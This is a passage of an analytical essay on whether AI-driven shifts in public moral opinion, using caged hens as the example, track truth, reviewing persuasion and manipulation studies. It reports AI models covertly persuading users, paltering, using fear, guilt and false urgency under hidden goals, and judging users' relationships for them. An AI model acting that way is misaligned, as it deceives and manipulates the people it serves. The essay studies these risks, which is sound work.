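The second link therefore holds only under some conditions, and the adviser has to ask which of them apply to her public. True claims have the clearest advantage when people can check the answer, but checkable answers are rare in the debate over cages. Listeners can notice that an argument contradicts itself or that a percentage doesn't add up, but most of the evidence comes from farms and laboratories they will never visit.

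Honest speakers can make up for this. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had argued for the right answer 90% of the time, its quiz takers would, by Liu's figures, have gained about 9 points in accuracy, however poor they were at spotting its errors. But the change tracks the truth only if the AI responds to the facts. If a model would condemn cages whatever the research had found, it and its listeners could be right about hens only by luck. The adviser could test for this by giving the model invented studies with opposite results and seeing whether its advice changes. She should also check what it leaves out, because a model can mislead people with true statements, which is called paltering.

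Hearing opposing speakers protects people from one who is wrong, but most people who ask an AI system about eggs get only one answer. They could ask for the other side, or ask a different company's model. However, two models trained on the same faulty study would share its error, and a debate between them might never reveal it.

Feedback is the hardest condition to provide on questions about hens, and feedback on other topics could mislead people. Someone who follows an AI's recipe finds out that evening whether it was any good. If it was, she may reasonably trust the next recipe more, but she may also come to trust what the AI says about hens, where its record might be much poorer.

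She can test this on factual questions about farming that researchers have settled but the public hasn't heard about. An AI would argue for the true answer with some people and the false answer with others, either alone or against an opponent. Half the participants would learn the right answer after each conversation. She should record how sure people were at the start and report the results for the unsure separately, since they are the most likely to ask.

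## Applying the test to values

The adviser can find out whether true claims have the advantage on farming questions with known answers. But her government wants to know why more people now think it is *wrong* to keep hens in cages, and there is no established answer to check that opinion against. She therefore can't calculate a truth advantage or say which listeners the AI misled, but she can still measure how much further people move after strong moral arguments than after weak ones. How to interpret the result depends on whether, and in what sense, a moral opinion can be correct.

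### What a moral opinion could track

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true no matter what anyone thinks. For a realist, the ten-point shift tracks the truth if it would not have happened had cages been acceptable. This test is hard to apply because realists usually think that basic moral truths could not have been different. For example, if it is wrong to torment an animal for fun, it makes little sense to ask what people would have believed had it been acceptable.

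The adviser can, however, test whether people's objections depend on how cages affect hens. Caging might be harmless if hens were as content in cages as anywhere else, so she could show some participants invented research finding that caged hens thrive and see whether they object less. She would tell them afterwards that she made it up. This tests only whether people respond to morally relevant facts, whatever their reasons, so someone who objected to cages solely because stressed hens lay fewer eggs would also pass.

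Other philosophers hold that better values are the ones people would keep after informed reflection, which means knowing the relevant facts, hearing the main arguments on both sides and having time to think. On this view, a shift in opinion tracks better values if it goes where such reflection would have led. The adviser can approximate this by finding people who turned against cages after talking to an AI, showing them what the AI left out, letting them hear the other side and asking them again a month later. Checking only that the new opinion lasts isn't enough, because people can keep an opinion for years without learning what they weren't told.

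However, different kinds of reflection may move people's values in different directions. In one experiment, people became more willing to accept harm for the sake of a better outcome after working through a set of trick questions. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. If people's values after reflection depend on which exercise the adviser sets, there may be no single set of values that they would hold on reflection.

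People who deny that there are moral truths think the value part of the shift can't bring anyone closer to the truth, but they can still care how it came about. One of them might be glad to have changed her mind because she noticed a conflict between two of her own commitments, and annoyed to have changed it because she heard the same claim forty times. For her, the argument-quality effect shows only whether the public changed in a way she approves of.

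### Splitting a moral argument

People who disagree about all this can agree that the factual beliefs behind a moral opinion are true or false. The adviser should therefore split each moral argument into its premises:

1. Caged hens are under chronic stress.
2. Cages have no benefit except cheaper eggs.
3. It is wrong to put animals under chronic stress just to make food cheaper.

If all three are true, it is wrong to keep hens in cages. Researchers can check the first two with hormone tests, disease records and farm accounts. The third is a value premise, and no measurement of hens will settle it. Some everyday words combine a factual claim with a value judgment. Someone who says "Cages are cruel" is describing what hens go through and also condemning it, so the adviser should rewrite the sentence as two statements before asking anyone to check it.

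The split also lets her separate a value shift from a change in factual belief. Suppose people rate how wrong cages are from 0 to 100. On average they say 70 if the hens are stressed and 20 if they aren't, and they think there is a 40% chance that the hens are stressed. If they weigh the two cases by their probability, their overall rating will be

0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 20 = 40

An AI could raise this to 50 by convincing people that the chance of stress is 60%, or by leaving that belief alone and persuading them to rate stressing hens 95 instead of 70. An ordinary poll would show the same ten-point rise either way. To tell the two apart, the adviser has to ask people how likely it is that the hens are stressed, and how wrong cages would be if they are and if they aren't.

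A value premise can be criticized even though nobody can measure it. Someone who accepts the third premise for dogs but not for hens needs a relevant difference between them, and if the difference is that hens don't feel pain, researchers can check that. In *what types of argument convince people* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a similar argument by Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer. They point out that $25 can prevent trachoma from blinding a child in a developing country, then ask how much the reader would give to save their own child's sight. The price is a factual claim, but the rest is an appeal to consistency, which a reader can answer by arguing that parents owe more to their own children. A fact-checker couldn't judge how good that answer is, but the adviser's experts could.

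### Advice with and without reasons

In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path, killing him. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) tested whether advice about this dilemma is more persuasive when it includes reasons. The 1,269 American participants read a transcript in which someone asked whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. The answer was for or against the sacrifice, with or without several sentences of argument, and came from either ChatGPT or "a moral advisor". The table shows how many participants then thought it right to push the stranger.

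| Adviser | Advice | With reasons | Without reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | For | 75% | 78% |
| Moral advisor | Against | 18% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | For | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT | Against | 27% | 23% |

The direction of the advice made an average difference of 50 points when reasons were given and about 56 when they weren't. Allowing for chance, the reasons could have reduced the difference by up to about 16 points or increased it by up to about 3, so they can't have added much to the effect of the advice.

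Krügel and colleagues think that people find the choice distressing, take any advice that gets them out of it, and afterwards tell themselves the advice was sound. Participants did notice the reasons, rating ChatGPT's advice 3.95 out of 6 for plausibility when it came with an argument and 3.29 when it didn't, but they followed it no more often. Those who followed the advice also found the same words more plausible from ChatGPT than from the moral advisor, even though they gave ChatGPT less moral authority. The researchers suggest that people were making up for the chatbot's lack of authority. Their explanation fits the data, but the experiment didn't measure distress. Either way, the adviser shouldn't use people's ratings of a moral argument as evidence that it moved them.

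The result has several limits. The question in the transcript included the fact that one death would save five, so even people who got bare advice to push had seen the main argument for pushing. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it can't show how much each recommendation changed people's views. The chatbot's text dates from December 2022, and ChatGPT later began to recognise the dilemma and stopped taking sides. A newer model might give reasons that add more to the effect of bare advice. The most important limit is that the experiment used a single hard dilemma, which the researchers chose because advice had strongly affected people's answers to it in an earlier study. Most adults in the imaginary country already have a settled view about cages, but few people have one about pushing someone off a bridge to save others.

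People seem more likely to change a moral judgment if they found it difficult to make. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 130 people in Japan about the footbridge dilemma and an easier version in which pulling a switch diverts the trolley. After reading a ChatGPT argument against their own answer, 32% changed sides in the switch version and 37% in the footbridge version. People who had found a judgment difficult were more likely to reverse it in both versions, while lower confidence was linked to more reversals in the switch version. Trust in AI made no detectable difference.

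The study had no group that answered twice without reading a counterargument, so some of these people might have changed sides anyway, though probably not many. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), 2,159 people each judged two everyday dilemmas twice, and only 5.3% of the control group's judgments weakened. That experiment also shows that people can change their moral judgments without hearing an argument. Among people who saw a brief summary of how controversial the case was, 15.9% of judgments weakened, and judgments also became stronger more often than in the control group.

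### Two systems with opposite principles

The advice in these experiments was short and concerned one or two cases. But in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version's arguments were based on duties, such as never using a person as a means, and the other's were based on outcomes.

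To measure the effect, the researchers used a method that Conway and Gawronski published in 2013. In half the dilemmas, causing harm leads to a better result overall. In the other half it doesn't, so both outlooks reject it. The outcome score is how much more often a person rejects harm when it does no good:

outcome score = share rejected when harm doesn't help − share rejected when it does

The duty score is the share of harmful acts a person rejects when harm helps, divided by one minus the outcome score. A person can therefore score high on both. For example, someone who rejects harm in nine of the ten cases where it doesn't help and four of the ten where it does has an outcome score of 0.5 and a duty score of 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8.

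In the first study, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone, discussed them with an AI a week later, and answered them alone again two weeks after that. The table gives average scores on a scale where one point is roughly one standard deviation.

| AI system | Score | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty-based | Duty | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Duty-based | Outcome | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
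| Outcome-based | Duty | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome-based | Outcome | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each system raised people's scores on its own principles and left their scores on the other's roughly unchanged. After two weeks the groups still differed by 0.53 standard deviations on duty and 0.73 on outcomes, and people had kept 70% to about 80% of the original shift. The lack of a control group doesn't weaken the comparison between the two systems, because the researchers assigned people to them at random.

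Lyu and colleagues take the lasting difference as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. But participants faced the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers. The second study gives better evidence that the effect extends to other issues. It had 274 American participants, including a control group that answered the dilemmas alone. Afterwards, everyone rated 11 proposed policies that the AI had not discussed, such as compulsory organ donation and legal euthanasia.

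The duty-based system raised duty scores by 0.77 standard deviations compared with the control group, and people with higher duty scores supported the policies less. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rise in duty scores lowered agreement with most of the policies by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The outcome-based system had no detectable effect of this kind. The estimates assume that higher duty scores caused the drop in support, but duty scores were not randomly assigned. Still, the adviser should ask about other issues besides hens, because conversations about one moral question may change answers to another.

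### Stricter and more lenient

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) pushed the same people towards strictness on some cases and leniency on others. Their final sample was 53 young adults recruited at one university in Hong Kong, of whom 47 returned for the follow-up. Each participant rated eight minor wrongs, such as a judge taking a case although he is friends with the defendant, from 1 (not immoral) to 9 (extremely immoral), and had a five-minute conversation after each rating. In four of the conversations, a chatbot discussed the case and secretly tried to change the participant's rating. The other four were about neutral topics such as cats and dogs.

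When someone's first rating of a case was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency. These ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and were 6.8 two weeks later. When the first rating was below 5, the chatbot argued for strictness. Among the 26 people who had such cases and completed the follow-up, ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and were 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the cases that people hadn't discussed stayed at about 5.4 throughout.

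That last average could hide changes in individual ratings. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one next time, even if nobody tries to persuade them, and high ratings that fall can cancel out low ones that rise. Teng and colleagues therefore looked separately at undiscussed cases with high first ratings. These ratings didn't fall detectably during the session, so the chatbot probably caused the immediate shift. Two weeks later they had fallen too, so it is unclear how much of the lasting leniency came from the chatbot.

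Participants found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing, so the researchers infer that they were unaware of the persuasion. But someone can notice an attempt to persuade them and still like the chatbot. The sample was also small, young and from a single university, so the same shifts might not appear in a whole country.

### When moving both ways is a bad sign

If an AI can move people towards either conclusion, their final opinions depend on which AI they happened to talk to. These studies may therefore seem to show that people's moral opinions don't track anything.

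But when both sides have good arguments, people who respond to reasons should move towards whichever side they hear. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a flock is stressed. If she hears only about a test result that favours stress with a likelihood ratio of 3, she should move to 75%. If she hears only about an equally strong result against it, she should move to 25%. Any fault lies in telling her about only one of the results.

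The inference is much stronger when the same people would accept opposite answers to the same question on equal terms, however good the arguments are. The footbridge experiment comes close. The researchers assigned participants at random, so the groups should have been alike. In the groups that got a moral advisor's opinion without reasons, 78% judged it right to push after advice to do so, and 19% after advice not to. At least 59% would therefore have given whichever answer the advisor recommended. Good arguments on both sides can't explain this, since the advice added no arguments to those in the question.

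Those people may have trusted the advisor to know better, which can be reasonable if the advisor has a good record. This advisor did not deserve that trust, because the recommendations originally came from ChatGPT, which had given opposite answers when the same question was worded differently. The advice that participants followed therefore depended on how someone else had worded the question.

The other experiments are weaker evidence. Lyu and colleagues used two moral traditions that philosophers have defended for centuries, so a student who is drawn first to Kant and later to Mill isn't necessarily gullible. Teng and colleagues had their chatbot argue in only one direction with each person on a given case. It argued towards the middle of the scale, or in a random direction if the person's first rating was exactly 5. They told it to raise real considerations, such as irreversible harm when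 arguing for strictness and pressure on the wrongdoer when arguing for leniency. People who had overlooked these may have had good reason to moderate their view. Neither team varied the quality of the arguments.

The adviser can run a better test on cages. Suppose strong arguments against cages raise people's wrongness ratings by 12 points, and strong arguments in favour lower them by 12. If weak arguments shift the ratings by only 3 points in either direction, people are responding to quality, and both sides have good arguments. If weak arguments shift them by 11, almost anyone can persuade these people, even with a bad argument.

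She should also have some people hear both sides, varying which side goes first. If people end up with about the same opinion in either order, their opinions could reflect the balance of the arguments. If they end up 10 points closer to the side they heard last, their opinions partly reflect the order of the conversations, which is irrelevant to the question about hens.

A public that passes the test may still be wrong. Listeners could follow good-looking arguments to a false answer on a factual question, and a moral realist should expect that this could happen on moral questions too. Someone who judges values by whether people would hold them after informed reflection can worry less about a public that passes, provided that people do hear both sides.

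### Teaching the ethics of meat

The experiments with AI may suggest that moral arguments do little more than any recommendation would. Studies of university teaching, on a subject close to the adviser's, give more reason for hope. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, divided 1,332 Californian students into two groups. One group read an article by the philosopher James Rachels, which argues that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals, and then discussed it for 50 minutes. The other read and discussed an article about giving to charity.

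About a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also had campus receipts for 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Schwitzgebel had predicted no detectable effect on purchases.

The researchers chose this topic partly because philosophers who write about it largely agree that a typical North American would do better to eat less factory-farmed meat. This agreement gives the study a rough substitute for a right answer, but philosophers who choose to write about animals may care about them more than most people do.

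All the instructors in the meat classes were vegetarians, so students might have been following them instead of the argument. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) addressed this with 730 more students and mostly non-vegetarian instructors. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%. Meat fell from 30% to 23% of all purchases but hardly changed in a comparison group. The drop in meat purchases was similar whether or not the instructor was vegetarian, though students who knew their instructor was vegetarian agreed more with the case against meat than those who knew theirs wasn't.

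Half the classes also watched a film with footage from factory farms. Students' opinions changed whether or not they saw it, with no detectable difference between the two groups. The film may have reduced meat purchases further. They fell from 30% to 21% among students who saw it and from 30% to 25% among those who didn't, but the researchers had usable receipts for only 113 of the students who took the classes.

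These studies show that ordinary teaching centred on an argument can change students' moral opinions and what they eat for lunch, but not which part of the teaching caused the change. Students heard one another's opinions, and when instructors invited them to pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, the share who pledged ranged from 5% to 79% between classes, which suggests that classmates influenced one another. Some students may have learned facts about farms without changing their values. No class read a weak argument against meat or a good argument for it, so nobody knows whether an article defending meat would have moved students as far the other way.

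### Strong and weak moral arguments

Arguments about charity have a mixed record. In *Engaging Charitable Giving*, Schwitzgebel, McVey and May (2022) compared philosophical arguments with a story about a child whom donations had helped. Schwitzgebel recounts that moving stories raised donations but the team's arguments did not. He and the psychologist Fiery Cushman then offered a $1,000 prize for an argument that worked, and received 90 entries. In *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, Schwitzgebel, Brodie and their co-authors tested five of the most promising entries on 2,161 people. Readers of these arguments gave about $1 more of a possible $10 bonus than readers of a control text.

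So moral arguments can move people, at least when someone selects them from a large pool. But the researchers selected these arguments because they seemed likely to raise donations, and an argument can raise donations without being good. The adviser would need experts to rate all 90 arguments without seeing how much each one raised.

Two experiments varied the strength of a moral argument. In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), Czech students read about consensual sex between adult siblings, then read either a strong or a weak argument that it was morally acceptable. Some had two minutes to think before judging and others had none. In 2012, Paxton, Ungar and Greene had found that the strong argument worked better when people had time to think.

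The new experiments didn't confirm this. With 347 students, neither argument strength nor time to think made a detectable difference. With 717, the strong argument did very slightly better, but time to think still made no detectable difference. The larger experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, so argument quality is unlikely to have a large effect in this case. But incest is an extreme case. Researchers use it because people keep condemning it even when they can't say why. Opinions about cages are probably easier to change.

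The adviser therefore has little direct evidence on the effect she most needs to know about. She should measure it herself, using many pairs of moral arguments, each with a strong and a weak version. In some pairs, the two versions would share the value premise and differ in their evidence. In others, they would share the facts and differ in how well they defend the value premise, for instance in whether they answer the objection that people matter more than hens. If people respond to quality only in the first kind of pair, they may be learning facts about hens but simply adopting the speaker's values.

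## Judging a shift across a whole public

The adviser hasn't yet examined the third link, that people hear a fair sample of the arguments that exist.

Suppose there are twenty equally strong arguments about cages, ten against and ten in favour. Each one should move a listener 2 points, and every adult in the imaginary country moves exactly 2 points for each argument she hears. This public would do perfectly in the adviser's experiments. Then people start asking an AI system about eggs, and it gives each of them eight arguments against cages and two in favour. Opinion moves toward thinking cages wrong by

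8 × 2 − 2 × 2 = 12 points

If the system had leaned the other way, opinion would have moved 12 points in the other direction.

This shift doesn't track the truth. Suppose the facts about hens had been different, so that only eight of the twenty arguments were against cages. The AI could still have given people those eight and two of the other twelve, and opinion would have moved the same 12 points. A fair sample of ten would have contained four arguments against cages and six in favour, and would have moved opinion 4 points the other way.

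The listeners judge each argument correctly but treat a selection of arguments as a fair sample. Someone listening to a lawyer doesn't make this mistake, because she expects him to have eight points for his client whatever the client did. A person who asks an AI about eggs usually doesn't know whether it favors one side, and it may do so on farming but not on taxes.

Hearing more arguments elsewhere won't necessarily reduce the shift. If she hears two new arguments on each side from her neighbours, she will have heard all ten against cages and four in favour, and her opinion will still be 12 points from where it started. If half the public uses another company's system that leans equally far the other way, the average won't move, but the two halves will end up 24 points apart.

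Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, is optimistic about the finding that AI persuades best with evidence and facts, although he notes that Lin and colleagues had instructed their model to argue that way. In the invented example, the AI persuades people entirely with good arguments, and a fact-checker would find nothing wrong with any of the ten, but the resulting shift in opinion still doesn't indicate what is true.

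The lean can be unintentional. In Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, Vargiu and Nai warn that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know". Their concern is inaccurate claims, but a model trained on more writing against cages than in favour could also have more good arguments against them. Users also affect which arguments they get, since someone who asks "Why are cages cruel?" will mostly get reasons why they are.

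Giving both sides equal time wouldn't solve the problem. If sixteen of the twenty arguments went against cages for hens, an answer with eight against and two in favour would be a fair sample. The adviser therefore needs a list of the existing arguments, rated for quality, to compare with what the AI tells people. Experts from both sides could draw up the list without using the AI. Even their list would depend on who had paid for research, which could favour egg producers because they have money to fund it.

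### Is it manipulation?

The AI in this example hasn't lied to anyone or frightened them, so it isn't obvious that it has manipulated them. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes that writers also disagree about the terms, with some treating manipulation as a kind of persuasion and others reserving "persuasion" for the rational kind. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, takes the second view. For him, persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation deceives them instead of giving them such reasons.

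The most detailed attempt to measure the difference between rational persuasion and manipulation is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers say that rational persuasion has transparent goals and relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, so it succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the listener examines it. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the listener's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. They consider the process of manipulation harmful even when it fails, and see further harm if it succeeds and leaves the person worse off. They contrast this with the European Union's AI Act, which bans manipulative practices only when these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

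By this definition, a developer who secretly told the AI to turn people against cages might be manipulating them, because the goal was hidden. If the AI's lean against cages was an accident of training, people would have heard the same ten arguments and moved the same 12 points, but the definition wouldn't apply because nobody deliberately bypassed their reasoning.

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them in one direction. In one version, the researchers also told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and made-up urgency. A comparison group read cards that favoured one side.

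In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one of these techniques when the researchers asked for them and 8.8% when they didn't. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, with no detectable difference between the two versions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while disparaging other groups was associated with more. These are only correlations, and a model might use appeals to fear when a listener is already resisting. Still, the adviser can't count manipulative sentences to estimate how much of a shift came from manipulation.

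The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists influence and manipulation as a risk from malicious use, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. It lists risks to human autonomy separately as a systemic risk, alongside effects on jobs. An accidental shift in opinion across a whole public fits better in the second category, since there may be no malicious user.

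A third approach looks at the effect on the person. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) ask in *Who's in Charge?* whether an AI leaves people with inaccurate beliefs, with value judgments that aren't really their own, or with actions that don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into thinking that economic needs should come first, or draft a public comment that doesn't say what she thinks. None of this requires bad intent, so the approach can also cover an AI that favors one side by accident.

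The drawback is that someone has to decide which values are really hers. Someone whose values changed because of a good argument and someone who gave in to pressure may give identical answers in a poll. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* suggests that one sign of manipulation is that people feel "played" and can't understand their own motives when they look back on a decision. But people feel played only if they notice the manipulation. The adviser could help them notice by showing them the eight arguments for cages that the AI left out and asking whether they stand by their opinion.

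### Outside the laboratory

How far a one-sided AI would move a public in practice is a separate question. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) say in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion relies on "enforced exposure", in which researchers have people talk to an AI about a topic the researchers chose. Under these conditions, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

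A member of that team then ran a study closer to ordinary life. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that, without telling them, argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third did too, and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

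The eight weeks of unannounced persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two answers, these effects amount to 1 and 21 percentage points. If the three groups were about equal in size, the smaller effect is hard to distinguish from zero.

The open conversation was about the policy, so it contained far more argument about it than occasional remarks in conversations about other things. It also came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. Because of these differences, the result doesn't show that hiding the purpose made the AI less persuasive.

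How quickly persuasion fades matters a lot for a shift that builds up over a year. PsyPost reports that about a third of the effect in Lin and colleagues' election experiments remained several weeks later. Hackenburg and colleagues, who studied 707 political issues, found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports that a chatbot arguing for immigration kept 57% of its effect after five weeks. In the contest with elite debaters, little of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months.

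The adviser can use Kalla's figures to check whether AI could plausibly have caused the ten-point shift. At the start of the year, 60% of adults didn't think cages were wrong. If eight weeks of occasional arguments changed the minds of 1% of them, the share against cages would rise by 0.6 points. A year has six and a half such periods, so even if the effects added up and never faded, the total would be about 4 points. If each of these adults instead had one open conversation and 21% changed sides, the share would rise by almost 13 points, but only about 4 would be left if two thirds of the effect faded before the poll.

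This calculation is rough, because food comes up more often than economic policy and a newer model might be more persuasive than Kalla's. But the adviser should also look for other causes, such as a television documentary or a disease outbreak on a farm. To measure the AI's effect directly, she could randomly give some people a version of their usual chatbot that avoids farming and compare their opinions with everyone else's a few months later.

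Hidden persuasion can work better on choices than on opinions. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an online shopping experiment in which one in five products was sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored product about 20% of the time. People who used an ordinary search page with sponsored placement picked one 22.4% of the time. The rate was 40.7% when a chatbot promoted the sponsored products and hid that it was doing so, and 55.5% when the chatbot promoted them openly and the products carried a "Sponsored" label.

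Shoppers probably had no firm view of most of the products, and they chose straight away. An AI that recommends groceries might therefore change which eggs people buy much more than their opinion of cages, so the adviser can't infer one from the other. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But across 15 combinations of model and conversation, those that changed attitudes most were not those that changed behaviour most. Telling the AI to provide more information increased its effect on attitudes but not on behaviour, so people may act for reasons that an experiment on opinions would miss.

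### Small effects on many people

Tadepalli (2026) concludes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's success at persuading people in experiments has not carried over to politics. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 American midterm elections, about 90% of it on the Republican side. If the advertisements had worked, he argues, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, of whom 1.7% replied. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand people contacted.

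He also points to foreign influence campaigns that used ChatGPT. None of the five in OpenAI's first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. He thinks persuasion is easier in experiments, because participants have agreed to pay attention and may not hold their beliefs very strongly.

The evidence from the polls is weaker than it looks. Polls can be wrong by several points for many reasons, so Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements, and a one-point effect would be undetectable within a four-point error. The low reply rate is more convincing, and it supports Simon's argument that the hard part is getting people's attention. Simon cites an estimate that, once a campaign has paid to reach people, persuading one voter costs between $48 and $75 with AI, compared with about $100 by traditional methods. That saving is too small to transform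 politics.

Attention is less of an obstacle when people come to the AI themselves. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42% of those, or roughly one adult in five, said they used them to search for information. She also reports that some chatbots recommend candidates. People who ask a chatbot which candidate to vote for start an openly persuasive conversation themselves. This weakens Kalla's argument that survey experiments overstate the danger because a chatbot can't force anyone into such a conversation.

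*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a much more extreme version of this worry, in which AI systems could influence a person, her friends and nearly all the information she sees. It argues that the truth would probably not win out. This is a prediction about future systems working against people, so neither Tadepalli's election evidence nor Kalla's experiment can refute it. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) thinks that today's systems probably don't outdo professionals in the real world, but adds that it is surprisingly hard to know. Linch also counts building relationships and capturing attention as persuasion, which a ten-minute conversation about a policy doesn't measure.

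A small effect on opinion can matter when it is added up across a whole public. In a country with 40 million adults, one percentage point is 400,000 people. If everyone uses the same AI system, or several that learned from the same material, small effects will add up instead of cancelling out. If a referendum on cages would otherwise finish at 49.6% to 50.4%, a one-point shift toward the losing side would reverse the result.

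Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and looked, among other things, for users who handed their moral judgments over to the AI. In some conversations, Claude called someone in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and said what to do about the relationship without asking what mattered to the user. Severe cases of each problem they studied occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but rates were higher for personal subjects such as relationships.

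A rare problem can still affect many people. If a system had 800 million weekly users who each had one conversation, and one conversation in 10,000 went badly wrong in this way, there would be 80,000 such conversations a week. However, Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, not changes in anyone's values. Judgments about thousands of different partners and parents also don't push public opinion in one direction, the way a shared lean on hens would.

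### Asking a public that the AI has already moved

Tomaino says his research began with the question of whether AI's biases could eventually become ours. If they can, developers who ask the public what values an AI should have face a further problem. An earlier version of the AI may already have shifted public opinion, in which case the developers are partly asking people to repeat what the AI told them.

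Suppose the AI condemns cages, and its developer thinks there is a 50% chance that this view is right, which could mean either true or what people would think after informed reflection. Suppose a majority of the public, judging for itself, would reach the right view 70% of the time. If the majority agrees with the AI without having talked to it, the likelihood ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, and the developer's confidence should rise to 70%.

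Now suppose that half the time the majority simply adopts the AI's view, and the other half it judges for itself. If the AI is right, the chance that the majority agrees is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85

If the AI is wrong, the chance of agreement is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. The likelihood ratio is now only 1.3, so the developer's confidence should rise from 50% to 57%. If the majority always followed the AI, agreement would give the developer no evidence about whether the AI is right.

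Disagreement, however, is as strong a sign as it ever was, because in this example the majority can disagree with the AI only when it has judged for itself. Disagreement should therefore lower the developer's confidence to 30%. A developer should be only slightly reassured to find that people have come to share the AI's view, but should take it seriously if they still reject that view after a year of conversations.

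Someone who thinks there are no right answers about values, and just wants the AI to follow the public, faces a similar problem. Suppose the developer has each new model take the majority's side, and its one-sided answers then move opinion by 12 points. A public with 51% against cages would move to 63%, and one with 49% against would move to 37%, so a 2-point difference would grow to 26. With effects as small as Kalla's over eight weeks, the gap would grow much more slowly, but a small accidental shift could still decide which side the next model takes.

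Developers also consult people by training models on users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. A model trained on such ratings could learn to make people's moral judgments for them. The researchers suggest that people might want to defer to the model, in which case the ratings are honest. But an honest rating that someone liked an answer doesn't show that the answer improved their values.

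A developer can reduce the circularity by using polls from before the AI was widespread, though these become less useful as facts and laws change. The developer could also poll people who don't use AI, but they may differ from users in other ways, and they hear the AI's arguments from neighbours who do use it. A better method would be to bring together a random group of citizens, let them question human experts from both sides for several days, and ask for their reasons as well as their votes. If they end up close to the AI's position after hearing the case against it, their agreement is much stronger evidence than agreement in a poll.

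### Auditing the shift

The adviser now has what she needs to judge a shift that has already happened. She should ask five questions:

1. What did people hear, and from whom?
2. Does the shift shrink when the AI gives no reasons, or bad ones?
3. Would opinion have gone the other way if the AI had taken the other side?
4. Does the shift survive the best opposing case?
5. Are its factual premises true?

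No single answer is enough to judge the shift. For example, it isn't a bad sign by itself that opinion would have gone the other way, since both sides may have good arguments. The table shows what she can conclude from some combinations of answers.

| What she finds | What she can conclude |
|---|---|
| Most of the shift remains when the AI gives only its verdict | People followed the AI, so the shift tracks the truth only if the AI does |
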